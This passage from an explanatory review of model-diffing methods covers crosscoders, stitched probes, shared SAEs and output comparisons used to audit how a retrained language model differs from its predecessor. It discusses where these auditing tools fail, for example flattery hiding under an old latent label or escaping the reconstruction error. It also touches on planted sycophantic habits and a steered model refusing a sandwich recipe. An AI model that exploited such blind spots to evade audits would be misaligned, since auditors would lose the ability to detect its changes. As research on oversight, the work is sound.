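In an ordinary crosscoder, a latent that mainly describes A can slightly lower the loss by gaining a short decoder vector for B, and may gradually become a shared latent. This cannot happen in a DFC, because B's reconstruction error does not affect the latents in $E_A$. The reserved latents still compete with the shared ones to be among the 200 latents active on an average token, so some preference for shared latents remains.

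In the main experiments, the dictionary had 131,072 latents, with 5% (about 6,550) reserved for each model and 90% shared. For Llama and Qwen, this division did not reduce quality on the usual measures. The DFC and an ordinary crosscoder both explained 81.7% of the variance, and 5.0% and 5.6% of their latents, respectively, were dead. Given a latent's label, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the latent from random ones with about 88% accuracy for both dictionaries.

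### A test with known differences

Since nobody knows which features two real models share, Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the DFC on synthetic activations. They defined 2,048 concepts as random directions in a 256-dimensional space. The two models shared 1,946 of these concepts, and each had 51 of its own. For each data point, the researchers activated a small random selection of concepts and computed each model's activation by adding up the selected concepts it had. They also passed model B's concepts through a random linear map with a constant shift, to imitate the unrelated coordinates of separately trained models.

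They compared the DFC with an ordinary crosscoder and a version of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' designated shared latents, training each on 800 million pairs of activations. They counted a concept as recovered if some decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Across five random seeds, the DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either alternative. Its lead was largest when there were fewer latents than concepts, which is probably usual for real models. All three methods learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shortest with the DFC.

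The DFC usually also had a higher rate of false positives. Some of the latents it marked as exclusive represented concepts that both models had, and others represented no concept at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff, because an auditor can check a false alarm but not a feature that never appears on the list. Their argument is reasonable for screening, as long as the list is short enough to check.

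The synthetic models are easier to compare than real ones because every shared concept has an exact counterpart with the same strength, so the two models never divide a subject into different features. The comparison also put designated shared latents at a disadvantage, since they need directions common to both models and the random map leaves almost none.

### Political and copyright latents in real models

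The first real diff compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and the second compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. In both, Claude Opus 4.1 labelled the latents and flagged those that seemed related to harmful or otherwise concerning content. The researchers then steered the models with promising candidates. A steering strength of 1 adds a latent at its highest activation in the training text, and a negative strength suppresses it.

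Steering one Qwen latent had a strong effect on answers to questions that are sensitive in China. Without steering, Qwen declined to answer a question about 4 June 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square crackdown. At a steering strength of −1.5, it described the protests, the use of the military and reports of civilian deaths. At +2, it defended the government's actions as a way of keeping the country stable. Across 30 questions on such topics, Claude rated the answers as closer to the Chinese Communist Party's positions at higher steering strengths, and the answers remained coherent.

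The latent's automatic label described terms related to human rights issues, dissent and the persecution of activists, topics that the Chinese government's critics raise more often than its supporters. The label gave little hint of the latent's link to pro-government answers, which only steering revealed. An auditor who read only the labels could have classified the latent as ordinary knowledge about China.

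Amplifying three narrower Qwen latents, for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese loans to developing countries, made the model state party positions when asked only what was on its mind. In Llama, the researchers found a latent for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is superior to other countries and has a special mission. Amplifying it made Llama's answers more boastful about the United States. Suppressing any of these four latents had no interpretable effect, so there is less evidence that the models' normal answers depend on them.

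To check that the American latent did not represent national pride in general, Jiralerspong and Bricken asked Llama to describe China, India and Italy. When they steered it with the latent, it described the United States instead. But this required steering strengths of 4, 10 and 5, far above anything the latent reached in ordinary text. Steering this strongly could probably force the topics of many latents into an answer, so the test is better evidence of what the latent represents than of what it normally does.

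In GPT-OSS-20B, they found a latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Suppressing it made the model attempt song lyrics it would otherwise have refused to write, but most of the lyrics were invented and the answers became much less coherent. Amplifying it could make the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. A second latent made the model call itself ChatGPT, but it did so reliably only at strengths that also made its answers incoherent.

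The DeepSeek model had its own latent for alignment with the Communist Party. Jiralerspong and Bricken regard this as a replication in a separate Chinese model. However, DeepSeek built this model on Qwen3-8B, so the two models probably inherited much of what they represent about China from the same pretraining. The result shows that the method can find a similar latent with a different comparison model, but it is not an independent replication.

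Steering with the main latents had almost no effect on the other model in each pair. A reserved latent's own decoder vector for the other model is zero, so adding it would change nothing. The result is therefore informative only if the researchers steered the other model with a translated vector.

These examples show less clearly how well the method can find problems that nobody suspects. Jiralerspong and Bricken expected the political latents because earlier research had reported censorship in another DeepSeek model. The flagging instructions also listed censorship as something to look for, and Anthropic says the researchers chose the four models because they seemed well suited to revealing notable differences. The copyright latent is better evidence, because the researchers had not known about that difference. A tester who asked both models for song lyrics would also have noticed it, but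 a diff is meant to find differences that testers have not thought to ask about.

### The exclusivity score

An exclusive latent may be one that the crosscoder failed to match. Jiralerspong and Bricken checked for this with their exclusivity score, which is 1 if a latent's steering effect carries over to the other model through a fitted map and 5 if it does not. They steered both models at 11 strengths from 0 to 10 on three open prompts, such as "Tell me something". Claude compared the answers, ignoring incoherence and differences in the strength at which a change appeared.

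The researchers excluded latents that were dead, were hard to label or had no recognisable steering effect in the model they came from, and they checked 25 of Claude's ratings by hand. A Llama latent for floating islands got the highest score, 5, because it made Llama write about a resort on a floating island, while its translation made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". A latent for time limits and problems in legal language got the lowest score, 1, because both models kept using the word "problem".

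The researchers sampled 500 reserved latents for each model from the DFC. From an ordinary crosscoder, they took the 500 latents for each model with the most extreme decoder norms. The DFC's scores were concentrated at 5, whereas the ordinary crosscoder also had many latents with a score of 1. Part of the reason is that most of the ordinary crosscoder's latents were not extreme enough to pass the strictest cut-off in the literature, which requires 95% of the total decoder norm to belong to one model. The average was 89% for the Llama latents and 83% for the Qwen latents. The two methods' shared latents had nearly identical scores.

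All the political latents scored 5, as did the three main latents from the second diff. But a random selection of other latents with the same score included ones for hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, and for leap years, Linux commands and dowries in Qwen. Both models can presumably discuss all of these topics, so a high score is weak evidence that their behaviour differs.

The way the score handles the map's constant term could also make latents look more exclusive than they are. If the map sends an activation $h$ to $Th+c$, adding a steering vector $d$ changes the result by:

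$$\big(T(h+d)+c\big)-\big(Th+c\big)=Td$$

The constant cancels, so the translated steering vector should be $Td$, but the published formula gives $Td+c$. If $c$ is large, it pushes the second model in the same direction whatever the latent represents, which would lower the similarity ratings. In three of the five worked examples, the translated vector did make Qwen repeat phrases about "the user", although Qwen might respond that way to any strong steering. The extra constant would affect both the DFC and the ordinary crosscoder, so it casts more doubt on the individual scores than on the comparison between the methods.

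A later study found no clear advantage for the DFC in a pair of related models. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) compares 36 DFCs with 12 ordinary crosscoders by how much they improved tool use in a target model and how much of the effect spilled over into the other model. The DFCs raised correct tool use by 30.5 percentage points in the target model and 6.1 in the other, while the ordinary crosscoders raised it by 32.9 and 8.9 points. The DFC's design should reduce spillover, but the difference in spillover was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

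### What the other reserved latents contained

The two diffs together reserved about 26,000 latents, each for a single model. Jiralerspong and Bricken present eight of them as their main findings, chosen for their clear labels and steering effects. The table shows results for the rest. A latent counts as readable if Claude could use its label to sort 20 passages with at least 80% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%.

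| | Qwen | Llama | DeepSeek | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved latents | 6,553 | 6,553 | 6,533 | 6,533 |
| Dead | 624 | 1,375 | 28 | 1 |
| Active but not readable | 800 | 1,045 | 1,129 | 1,077 |
| Readable | 5,129 | 4,133 | 5,376 | 5,455 |
| Flagged by Claude | 251 | 351 | 185 | 276 |
| Main findings | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

About 77% of the reserved latents were readable, but Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the exclusive latents do not capture meaningful differences in behaviour. Irrelevant latents were therefore a bigger problem than unreadable ones.

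Flagging reduced the list to 1,063 latents, but Claude was instructed to judge whether a latent related to harmful content and had no information about the other model. It therefore flagged dangerous topics whether or not the models differed on them. Of the 351 flagged Llama latents, 141 concerned sexual content and 96 violence. Claude could also miss a latent for an unusual habit, such as agreeing with the user more often, if its label sounded harmless.

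Many of the flagged latents had a near-duplicate in the other model's reserved part. Llama's and Qwen's reserved parts both contained latents for hacking, sexual content, violence, medical misinformation, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules. The second diff produced almost the same list of duplicates. When the researchers prompted the models on these topics, both models in each pair refused in similar ways. The political latents were an exception, since Llama's part had no latent for Communist Party positions and Qwen's had none for American exceptionalism.

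Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the two models may produce the same refusals through different internal mechanisms. That is possible, but the design of the DFC could produce duplicate latents even if the mechanisms were the same. Suppose each model has only 1,000 features that the other lacks, and the researcher reserves 6,550 exclusive latents for each. The remaining 5,550 cannot become shared, so they either stop activating or reduce the reconstruction error by representing features that both models have. Even a DFC trained on two identical copies of a model could therefore produce thousands of exclusive latents.

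Jiralerspong and Bricken's preliminary experiments on fine-tuned models fit this explanation. When they compared a base model with its fine-tuned version, they again found exclusive latents that mirrored each other. Related models should have fewer real differences, so more of the reserved latents should have nothing exclusive to describe.

The number of reserved latents therefore cannot measure how much a successor has changed, because the researcher chooses that number and only dead latents reduce it. The share of dead latents isn't a reliable guide either. It was 21% for Llama's part in the diff between Llama and Qwen, and nearly zero for both parts in the diff between GPT-OSS and DeepSeek. There is no obvious reason to think that the second pair differs so much more than the first.

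### Which latents came back in other runs

Anthropic reports that the Communist Party latent appeared in five out of five runs and the American exceptionalism latent in four out of five. The runs differed in how much of the dictionary was reserved for each model. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers trained one DFC with 1% reserved for each model, one with 3% and three with 5%.

| Latent | 1% | 3% | 5%, run 1 | 5%, run 2 | 5%, run 3 |
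|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communist Party alignment | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| American exceptionalism | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Chinese loans | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Hong Kong | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Taiwan | no | no | yes | yes | no |

Latents for Covid-19's origins, the persecution of the Falun Gong religious movement, the South China Sea and Native American history each appeared in only one run. The narrower latents were rarer in the DFCs with smaller reserved parts, so a smaller reserved part gives a shorter but less detailed list.

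An auditor would usually see the results of only one run. If a latent has a 40% chance of appearing in each run, as the figures for Hong Kong and Taiwan roughly suggest, the auditor would need six runs for a 95% chance of finding it at least once. For a latent with a 20% chance, the auditor would need 14.

The table may exaggerate how much the runs disagreed. In the third 5% run, no latent represented Taiwan alone, but the label of the broad Communist Party latent mentioned Taiwan, Tibet and the Tiananmen Square protests. In the second run, two separate latents covered Taiwan. The runs seem to have divided the same political topics in different ways, much as the SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues divided regions of the activation space differently. For screening, it may be enough that some latent leads the auditor to the right subject.

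However, the Communist Party latent has a perfect record only if we are generous about which latents count as the same. In the second 5% run, its label described authoritarian governments, censorship and human rights violations, particularly under communist regimes. The ordinary crosscoder had a latent with a very similar label, but it ranked only 1,898th by relative decoder norm. An auditor who read the top 1,310 latents, as many as the smallest DFC reserved for each model, would have missed it.

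### The missing control with two seeds

Llama and Qwen differ in their developers, data, tokenizers and random initial weights. Any of these could explain why a latent appears in only one model. Running the same DFC on two models that differ only in their random seed would show what retraining alone contributes.

The researcher sets the number of reserved latents, so this control would have to compare their properties, such as how many score 5 for exclusivity and how many change the model's behaviour when used for steering. Suppose 60% of the reserved latents scored 5 in the control and 65% in the diff between Llama and Qwen. A score of 5 would then be almost no evidence that an individual latent reflects a difference that retraining alone does not explain. If only 5% scored 5 in the control, the same score would be strong evidence of such a difference.

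No published study appears to have run this control with a crosscoder. The closest experiment used separate SAEs. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared Pythia-160M, a small transformer, with a 130-million-parameter Mamba model, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. Both models had the same tokenizer and training data. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on every layer and ran a million tokens through both models. For each Pythia latent, they looked for the Mamba latent whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

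They then repeated the comparison with a second Pythia model trained from a different seed, and with a second set of SAEs for the original Pythia model.

| What differs | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the training of the SAEs | 0.81 |
| Also the model's seed | 0.76 |
| Also the architecture | 0.74 |

Perfect agreement would be 1. The average was 0.19 lower even when the model was unchanged. It fell by another 0.05 when the researchers used a model with a new seed, and by only 0.02 more when they also changed the architecture. Most of the mismatch therefore came from the SAEs. This is encouraging for auditors comparing models with different architectures, but it also means that a latent without a counterpart may be due more to the SAE than to the model.

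The gap between a new seed and a new architecture is small partly because Mamba has 24 layers to Pythia's 12, which gave the search twice as many latents in which to find a good match. The average also doesn't show which latents matched well. More than 30% of the Pythia latents had a correlation above 0.95 with some Mamba latent, but the pairs with correlations near 1 mostly responded to single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Pairs with more abstract meanings mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Features for deception or for recognising a test would presumably belong to this more abstract group.

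Some exclusive latents in a control with two seeds could be real differences, because retraining can also change behaviour. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.81 between models pretrained separately with the same recipe, and 0.99 between models that share a base model. The control would still be worth running, and pairs of small models like the two Pythias already exist.

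### Mixture-of-experts and dense models

Chaudhari and colleagues came closer to isolating a single cause by comparing a mixture-of-experts model with a dense one, which uses all its parameters for every token. They trained both from scratch on equal amounts of scientific papers, code and simple stories, with the same number of active parameters per token. Their crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance in the models' third-layer outputs.

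The 3,226 latents exclusive to the dense model made up 14% of the total, and the 910 exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model made up 4%. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the mixture-of-experts model learned fewer but more specialised features. The evidence for specialisation is weak, because the researchers did not examine what the latents represented. The latents exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model were frequently active, which could equally mean that they combined several unrelated things.

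The researchers may also have corrected a problem that did not exist. When models are trained separately, nearly right angles between a latent's two decoder vectors are normal, even if the models share the feature. The researchers' first crosscoder classified many latents with such vectors as shared, and they took this as a sign that it overestimated how much the models had in common. They then added designated shared latents. The method requires these to have almost identical vectors in the two models, so their similarity is no evidence that they matched the models' features better than the old latents had.

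Training a second dense model with a different seed would have shown how many of the 3,226 latents were due to the architecture. If the two dense models had produced a similar number, the figure would have been weak evidence about mixtures of experts.

### Successive generations of one model

None of these pairs is a model and its retrained replacement. Anthropic said in March 2026 that it had not yet applied the DFC to frontier models, and no crosscoder study of successive model generations that were pretrained separately appears to have been published since. Later studies have mostly returned to models related by further training or distillation.

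*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* provides a tool that would suit several generations. It trains a single crosscoder on several models and extends the relative decoder norm to all of them, so that each latent has one share per model. With three generations, a latent with equal norms in all three has a share of one third in each. A latent with shares of 0, 0.5 and 0.5 appeared in the second generation and persisted in the third. The auditor could follow it through one dictionary instead of through a chain of pairwise matches, in which errors accumulate. However, the dictionary would have to describe three models with the same number of latents, so rare features would be harder to cover.

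A predecessor and its successor should be easier to match than Llama and Qwen, but the differences worth finding would probably be smaller. Llama and Qwen come from countries with different censorship laws, and two releases from the same company are unlikely to differ in that way. If the two generations differed in only a few hundred features, a DFC that reserved 6,550 latents for each model would fill most of them with features that both models have, and the auditor would have to find the real differences among them.

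## Reusing the predecessor's labels, probes and steering vectors

The latents of a new crosscoder have no labels, even if auditors spent months labelling a dictionary for the predecessor. Those auditors may also have trained probes that flag wrong answers, or found steering vectors that make the predecessor refuse more often. All these tools use the predecessor's coordinates, so they are useless on a retrained successor until someone translates them. If the translation is good enough, the auditor can check the successor for everything the old audit could find, without a joint dictionary or a new audit.

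### Stitching two models together

The simplest translation is a stitch, an affine map from one model's activations to the other's. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, train two at once, between a smaller and a larger model. If the smaller one is the predecessor, the loss is:

$$L=\mathrm{MSE}\big(T_\uparrow(h^P),h^S\big)+\mathrm{MSE}\big(T_\downarrow(h^S),h^P\big)+\alpha\Big[\mathrm{MSE}\big(T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(h^P)),h^P\big)+\mathrm{MSE}\big(T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(h^S)),h^S\big)\Big]$$

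MSE is the mean squared error. The first two terms train each map to predict one model's activations from the other's. The terms in brackets penalise differences between an activation and the result of mapping it to the other model and back.

To use an old probe, the auditor maps the successor's activation into the predecessor's space with $T_\downarrow$ and applies the probe there. To use an old steering vector, the auditor maps it into the successor's space by multiplying it by the matrix of $T_\uparrow$, leaving out the constant. To use a whole SAE, the auditor maps the successor's activation down, encodes and decodes it, and maps the result back up. Because the maps are affine, these steps amount to a new SAE for the successor, and each latent keeps its old label.

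Chen and colleagues tested the stitches by running text through the first layers of one model and the remaining layers of the other. The table shows how much higher the prediction loss was than that of the model that supplied the remaining layers.

| Pair | Smaller to larger | Larger to smaller | Larger to smaller and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 27% | 17% | 4.7% |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 11% | 9.1% | 1.4% |
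| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 39% | 8.3% | 13% |

When GPT-2 small's early layers processed the text and GPT-2 medium's later layers finished the computation, the loss was 3.08, almost the same as GPT-2 small's own 3.07. The larger model's later layers could not make up for what the smaller model's early layers did not represent.

Some tools transferred better than others. On eight classification tasks, probes trained on Pythia 70M were about as accurate on the translated activations of Pythia 160M as probes trained on the larger model itself. Transferred steering vectors that make Gemma answer in another language worked nearly as well as native ones for some languages and hardly at all for others. They tended to work better for common languages. Transferred SAEs were clearly worse than native ones, leaving up to 42% of the variance unexplained in the Gemma pair. One reason is that a translated SAE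 can describe no more dimensions of the larger model than the smaller model has.

A translated SAE is still a good starting point for further training. For the Pythia pair, it reached high levels of variance explained with 30 to 50% less compute than an SAE trained from scratch, and its decoder vectors rotated less during training. An auditor could look at the latents whose decoder vectors rotated most, much as in stage-wise diffing, and relabel only those.

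For an auditor, which features transfer well matters more than how well features transfer on average. Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content. They classed a feature as structural if it was active in every version and as semantic otherwise. Structural features mostly transferred well, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or badly. Features for deception or dangerous requests would be semantic, so an auditor would have to check each one.

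A feature can also keep its old function and gain another. In GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues found a feature that switches off an attention head. Its translation did the same in GPT-2 medium but also helped switch attention on, which they could not explain.

All these pairs had the same tokenizer and the same training data, so they resemble a successor retrained with little change except its size.

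### Probes and steering across model families

Sudakov and colleagues used MATCHA, the method that learns which layers correspond, to test transfer between different model families. For each of seven models, they trained a probe to predict whether the model's answer to a trivia question would be wrong. They then translated other models' activations into that model's space and applied the probe to them.

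They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. With MATCHA, the AUC was 0.68 when the two models had equal depth and 0.69 when the model under test had fewer layers than the probe's own model. It was 0.66 when the model under test had more layers, as a successor often would. In that case, the simpler method of matching layers by relative depth did almost as well, at 0.65.

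These scores are too low for an auditor to rely on the probe. They may also overstate what was transferred, because some questions are hard for every model, and a probe that had only learned to recognise hard questions would score above 0.5 on any model. An auditor could rule this out by testing the probe only on questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

To steer the new model, Sudakov and colleagues translated its activation into the old model's space, applied the old steering vector and translated the resulting change back. They used a vector that affects refusals, and MATCHA transferred it better than the other maps did on all three sets of prompts.

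Wu and Che give clearer figures for refusals. They found the latents that separated refusing from complying in their dictionary for four models, and used them to steer a fifth model through its linear decoder, which they had fitted on neutral text only. Mistral's refusals of harmful requests rose from 28% to 58%. In a second experiment, Qwen's rose from 74% to 98%. Neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests. This is good evidence that a direction found in old models can control a separately trained one, at least for a behaviour as widespread as refusal.

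### Looking up old labels in a new model

Old labels can also serve as search terms. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend et al., 2025) starts from a labelled SAE for Gemma 2 2B, which it calls a Concept Atlas. It runs the same passages through Gemma and a new model, and records the highest value that each SAE latent and each of the new model's units reaches in a passage, which avoids having to pair the two models' tokens. It then fits a map between the two sets of values. A rotation worked better than the alternatives it tried. The map ranks the new model's units by how well they match a given label, such as "chess".

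In three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, high-ranking units for chess were active on commentary about chess games or chess programs. Units for dreams and vivid experiences matched their topic less closely. One was active on text about a hallucination caused by tiredness, and another on text about a passenger who woke as the plane landed.

This map, like any fitted map, returns a match even when the successor lacks the feature, so the search cannot show that the successor has lost a concept.

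### One dictionary for several models

Ognev and colleagues designed SharedSAE so that labels would carry over between models. Its dictionary has 32,768 latents, and each of the four models has its own encoder and decoder. For each token, the method selects the same 128 latents for all the models. The selection is based on all the models in half of the training steps, and on one randomly chosen model in the other half. Each decoder is trained to reconstruct its own model's activation from that model's latent strengths, and separately from those of each other model. After training, an auditor can run any one of the models without the others.

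Two older methods with similar aims, universal SAEs and SPARC, were first built for vision or multimodal models. In a universal SAE, one randomly chosen model encodes each batch of data and all the models decode the result. SPARC always selects latents jointly during training. Ognev and colleagues trained both on their four language models. The table shows the results when each model selects its latents alone. The correlation compares a latent's strength in two models on the same tokens.

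| Method | Variance explained | Median correlation between models |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs, latents matched afterwards | 83.1% | 0.43 |
| SharedSAE | 80.3% | 0.79 |
| Universal SAE | 76.0% | 0.00 |
| SPARC | 61.3% | 0.00 |

SharedSAE explained 80.3%, which is 96.6% of what the separate SAEs explained. Its correlation rises from 0.79 to 0.90 with joint selection, while two SAEs trained on the same Qwen model from different seeds had a correlation of 0.77. SharedSAE's 0.79 is partly a product of its training, which rewards agreement. The zeros for the older methods are partly due to rarely used latents, and those correlations come from shorter training runs than SharedSAE's.

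When 128 latents per token were selected separately for each of the four models, less than half (59) were common to all four for a typical token.

To test whether one label fits all four models, Ognev and colleagues had a language model describe 100 latents and scored the descriptions. Only about 17% of the latents had a description that scored at least 0.9 for clarity in at least one model. Across all four models, those descriptions averaged 0.85 for clarity but only 0.21 for faithfulness, a measure of whether changing the latent produces the behaviour described. The separate SAEs also had few clear descriptions, so sharing a dictionary across models does not explain the shortage. An auditor who hopes to reuse a fully labelled dictionary may therefore find that most of its labels were already poor.

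The results were much better in a second test, in which 88 of 90 latents got the same description from all four models. The researchers had chosen these latents because many models used them and their strengths correlated, so disagreement was unlikely.

A dictionary trained to be shared across models is poorly suited to finding differences between them. Ognev and colleagues took 66 latents that seemed specific to one model and checked the encoders' responses before any selection. Only 24 responded in a single model, and 21 of these belonged to Gemma, whose activations were far larger than the other models'.

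### Attaching a successor to the frozen dictionary

SharedSAE's most useful feature for an auditor is that a new model can be added later. The old encoders, decoders and labels stay fixed, and the researchers train only an encoder and a decoder for the new model. In half of the training steps, the old models determine which latents are used for each token, so the new encoder learns to detect the same latents. In the other half, the new model alone determines them, so that its encoder also learns to work without the old models.

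| Attached model | Relation to the models in the dictionary | Variance explained, relative to its own SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the original four in turn | left out while the other three trained the dictionary | 97.9% on average |
| Qwen3.5-2B | later generation of Qwen3, mostly with a different kind of attention | 97.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 | 100.6% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | from another developer | 101.0% |

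Qwen3.5 comes closest to the case of a successor, because the dictionary already covered Qwen3. When Qwen3.5 ran by itself, the dictionary explained 78% of its variance if training had included steps in which the new model chose alone, but only 35% if it had not.

There is less evidence on how well the old descriptions fit. The median correlation between latent strengths in the attached models and the old models was 0.78 to 0.79, about the same as among the original four. Ognev and colleagues also examined six labelled latents in Qwen3.5, the Llama model and Hunyuan. All three activated these latents in contexts similar to those in the old models, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.99. The correlations were at least 0.95 for a latent for "would" in hypothetical clauses, but 0.74 to 0.86 for a latent for hedged claims. The more abstract features that interest auditors may therefore transfer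 less exactly, though six latents are too few to be sure.

High scores for variance explained could even be a sign that the old labels no longer fit. Only the old models' parts of the dictionary are frozen, so the new encoder and decoder can learn anything that lowers the reconstruction error. About 59% of the dictionary's latents were active on fewer than one token in 1,000 in every original model. If the successor has a new feature for flattery, training could assign it to one of these rarely active latents. The reconstruction would be excellent, but the flattery would appear under an old label such as "tax statutes".

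An auditor could look for such takeovers by comparing how strongly each latent activates in the two models on each token. A low correlation would suggest that the label no longer fits. But 925 latents had correlations near zero even among the original four models, so this check would raise many false alarms.

The test text also matters. Ognev and colleagues used educational web pages, which are unlikely to activate the chat features of a model fine-tuned for chat. The 100.6% for the Llama model is therefore almost no evidence of whether the old dictionary covers those features.

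### The reconstruction error as a diff

Takeovers cannot happen if the auditor fits only a decoder for the successor, as Wu and Che do. The old models alone then determine which latents are active and how strongly, so the successor has to be described using those latents. Anything new in the successor should end up in the reconstruction error.

In the toy model, suppose the retrained successor has the predecessor's two dimensions, rotated by 90 degrees, and a third for flattery. On a French contract with flattery of strength 5, its activation is (−1.6, 3.2, 5). The map down to the predecessor gives (3.2, 1.6), the same as without flattery, so none of the old probes can detect the flattery. The map back up gives (−1.6, 3.2, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 0, 5) that contains only the new feature.

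Real errors are not so clean. Ognev and colleagues compared three ways of attaching a model to their dictionary:

| Method | Gemma 3 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| New encoder and decoder | 98.4% | 97.2% |
| New decoder only | 79.5% | 88.1% |
| Linear map into an old model's space | 69.2% | 67.0% |

The figures are again relative to each model's own SAE. When only the decoder is new, the dictionary misses much more, but much of what it misses may be old features that it captures badly in the new model.

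Wu and Che's own figures suggest the same. Their dictionary trained on four other models left 73% of Qwen's variance unexplained, and a similar dictionary trained with Qwen included still left 53% unexplained. Leaving Qwen out therefore accounts for only about 20 of the 73 percentage points, and even those may not all come from features that the other models lack.

The size of the error is hard to interpret even for one model. Wu and Che report that 59% of the variance was unexplained for Mistral in one experiment, but 12% for Mistral with a planted habit in another. They may have averaged over dimensions differently in the two experiments. An auditor should not use the unexplained variance to measure how much a successor has changed.

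The error's contents are more informative. Wu and Che searched the error for planted habits and also tried the method without planting anything. For the second test, they trained an SAE on the error for each of two models, using ordinary web text. This produced 2,939 active latents for Mistral and 6,723 for Qwen, which they narrowed down by comparing transcripts about politics with neutral ones.

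Qwen's error contained latents for emergency powers, the suspension of media during unrest, and arguments that put public order above individual rights. Wu and Che then suppressed these directions while Qwen generated answers. Refusals fell from 100% to 64% on one set of prompts, and answers that stressed law and order fell from 100% to 42% on another. Answers on unrelated subjects such as mathematics and cooking hardly changed.

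This agrees with the political latents that Jiralerspong and Bricken found in a newer Qwen model. But both rates started at 100%, so any disturbance could only lower them, and Wu and Che acknowledge that such interventions can make answers generic. They also found political latents because they searched for politics, and the same search in Mistral's error turned up latents for denying protest permits and for treating surveillance as a response to terrorism.

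The error can serve as a diff, but in these experiments the researchers always knew which subject to search. An auditor without a suspicion would face thousands of unlabelled latents, about as many as a dedicated feature crosscoder reserves for each model. The auditor could shorten the list by training a second SAE on the dictionary's reconstruction error on the predecessor. If a latent from the successor's error is active on the same tokens as one from the predecessor's, it probably represents an old feature that the dictionary never captured, and the auditor can set it aside.

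A new feature can also produce no error. If the successor flatters the user in every French text used to fit the decoder, the decoder will learn to predict flattery from the old French latent, and no error will remain on those texts. Wu and Che reduce this risk by fitting the decoder on neutral text and looking for unwanted habits in other text. This works only if the habit is rare in the neutral text. If the successor had become slightly more flattering everywhere, the change could go undetected, because the decoder would learn the flattery as part of how the new model represents ordinary language.

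## Comparing what the models write instead of their internals

An auditor can give two models the same prompts and compare their answers. This requires no matching of weights, layers or tokens, so it works whether or not the models share a lineage. It also works when the auditor can only send prompts and read the answers.

Unlike an ordinary behavioural test, output-based diffing starts from varied prompts and searches the answers for differences that nobody specified in advance.

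### Two ways to search the answers

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two methods in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*. For each pair of models, they collected answers to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots. They kept another 500 prompts to check the results.

In one method, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares the answers directly:

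1. Gemini reads both answers to a prompt and lists the differences, for example that model A is more verbose.
2. The researchers replace the models' names with a placeholder and group similar differences into clusters. Remarks about verbosity then end up together, whichever model they were about.
3. Gemini summarises each cluster as a hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers".
4. The researchers assign the hypothesis to the model that most of the remarks named. If that model accounts for less than 65% of them, they drop the cluster.

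The other method comes from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025). It passes both models' answers through a third model, the reader, which has an SAE with labelled latents. The reader was Llama 3.3 70B in both studies. For each latent, the researchers count the answers in which it is active on at least one token. If a latent for tables, for example, is active in 14% of the successor's answers and 1% of the predecessor's, it is a candidate difference. Gemini then relabels the latents with the largest gaps and turns them into hypotheses.

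Kempf and colleagues gave the reader each prompt along with its answer, because "Yes, you should do it" can be good or terrible advice depending on the question.

The reader model stays the same when the developer retrains the model under audit, so the labels on the reader's latents never need translating. But those latents describe how the reader represents a text, which may differ from how the model that wrote the text represented it.

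### What "competitive" means

To check the hypotheses, Gemini judged for each held-out prompt whether the behaviour was stronger in one model's answer, in the other's or in neither. It did not know which model the hypothesis named. If it picked the expected model $r$ times and the other model $w$ times in $n$ comparisons, the scores are:

$$\text{frequency}=\frac{r+w}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{accuracy}=\frac{r}{r+w}$$

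A hypothesis that doesn't help distinguish the models would have an accuracy of about 50%. Jiang and colleagues had used a single score, roughly $(r-w)/n$, which combines accuracy with how often the behaviour appears. The score is 0.1 both for a behaviour that appears in 10% of comparisons, always in the expected model, and for one that appears in every comparison with an accuracy of 55%. An auditor looking for rare, dangerous behaviour needs to tell these two cases apart.

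Three other language models rated each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for how interesting it was. The table gives examples for the three pairs of models.

| Pair | Method | Reported difference | Accuracy | Frequency | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, before and after training on risky financial advice | language model | unethical or dangerous advice | 100% | 3.4% | 2.7 |
| | reader SAE | harmful advice presented as a simple, confident solution | 96.5% | 17.2% | 4.3 |
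| Gemma 2 9B, before and after training to assume a female user | language model | invented or false details | 72.0% | 26.5% | 4.0 |
| | reader SAE | repetitive or nonsensical text | 88.6% | 7.0% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stable and preview versions | language model | more tables | 96.5% | 11.4% | 1.0 |
| | reader SAE | more of the characters that draw tables | 95.7% | 9.2% | 1.0 |

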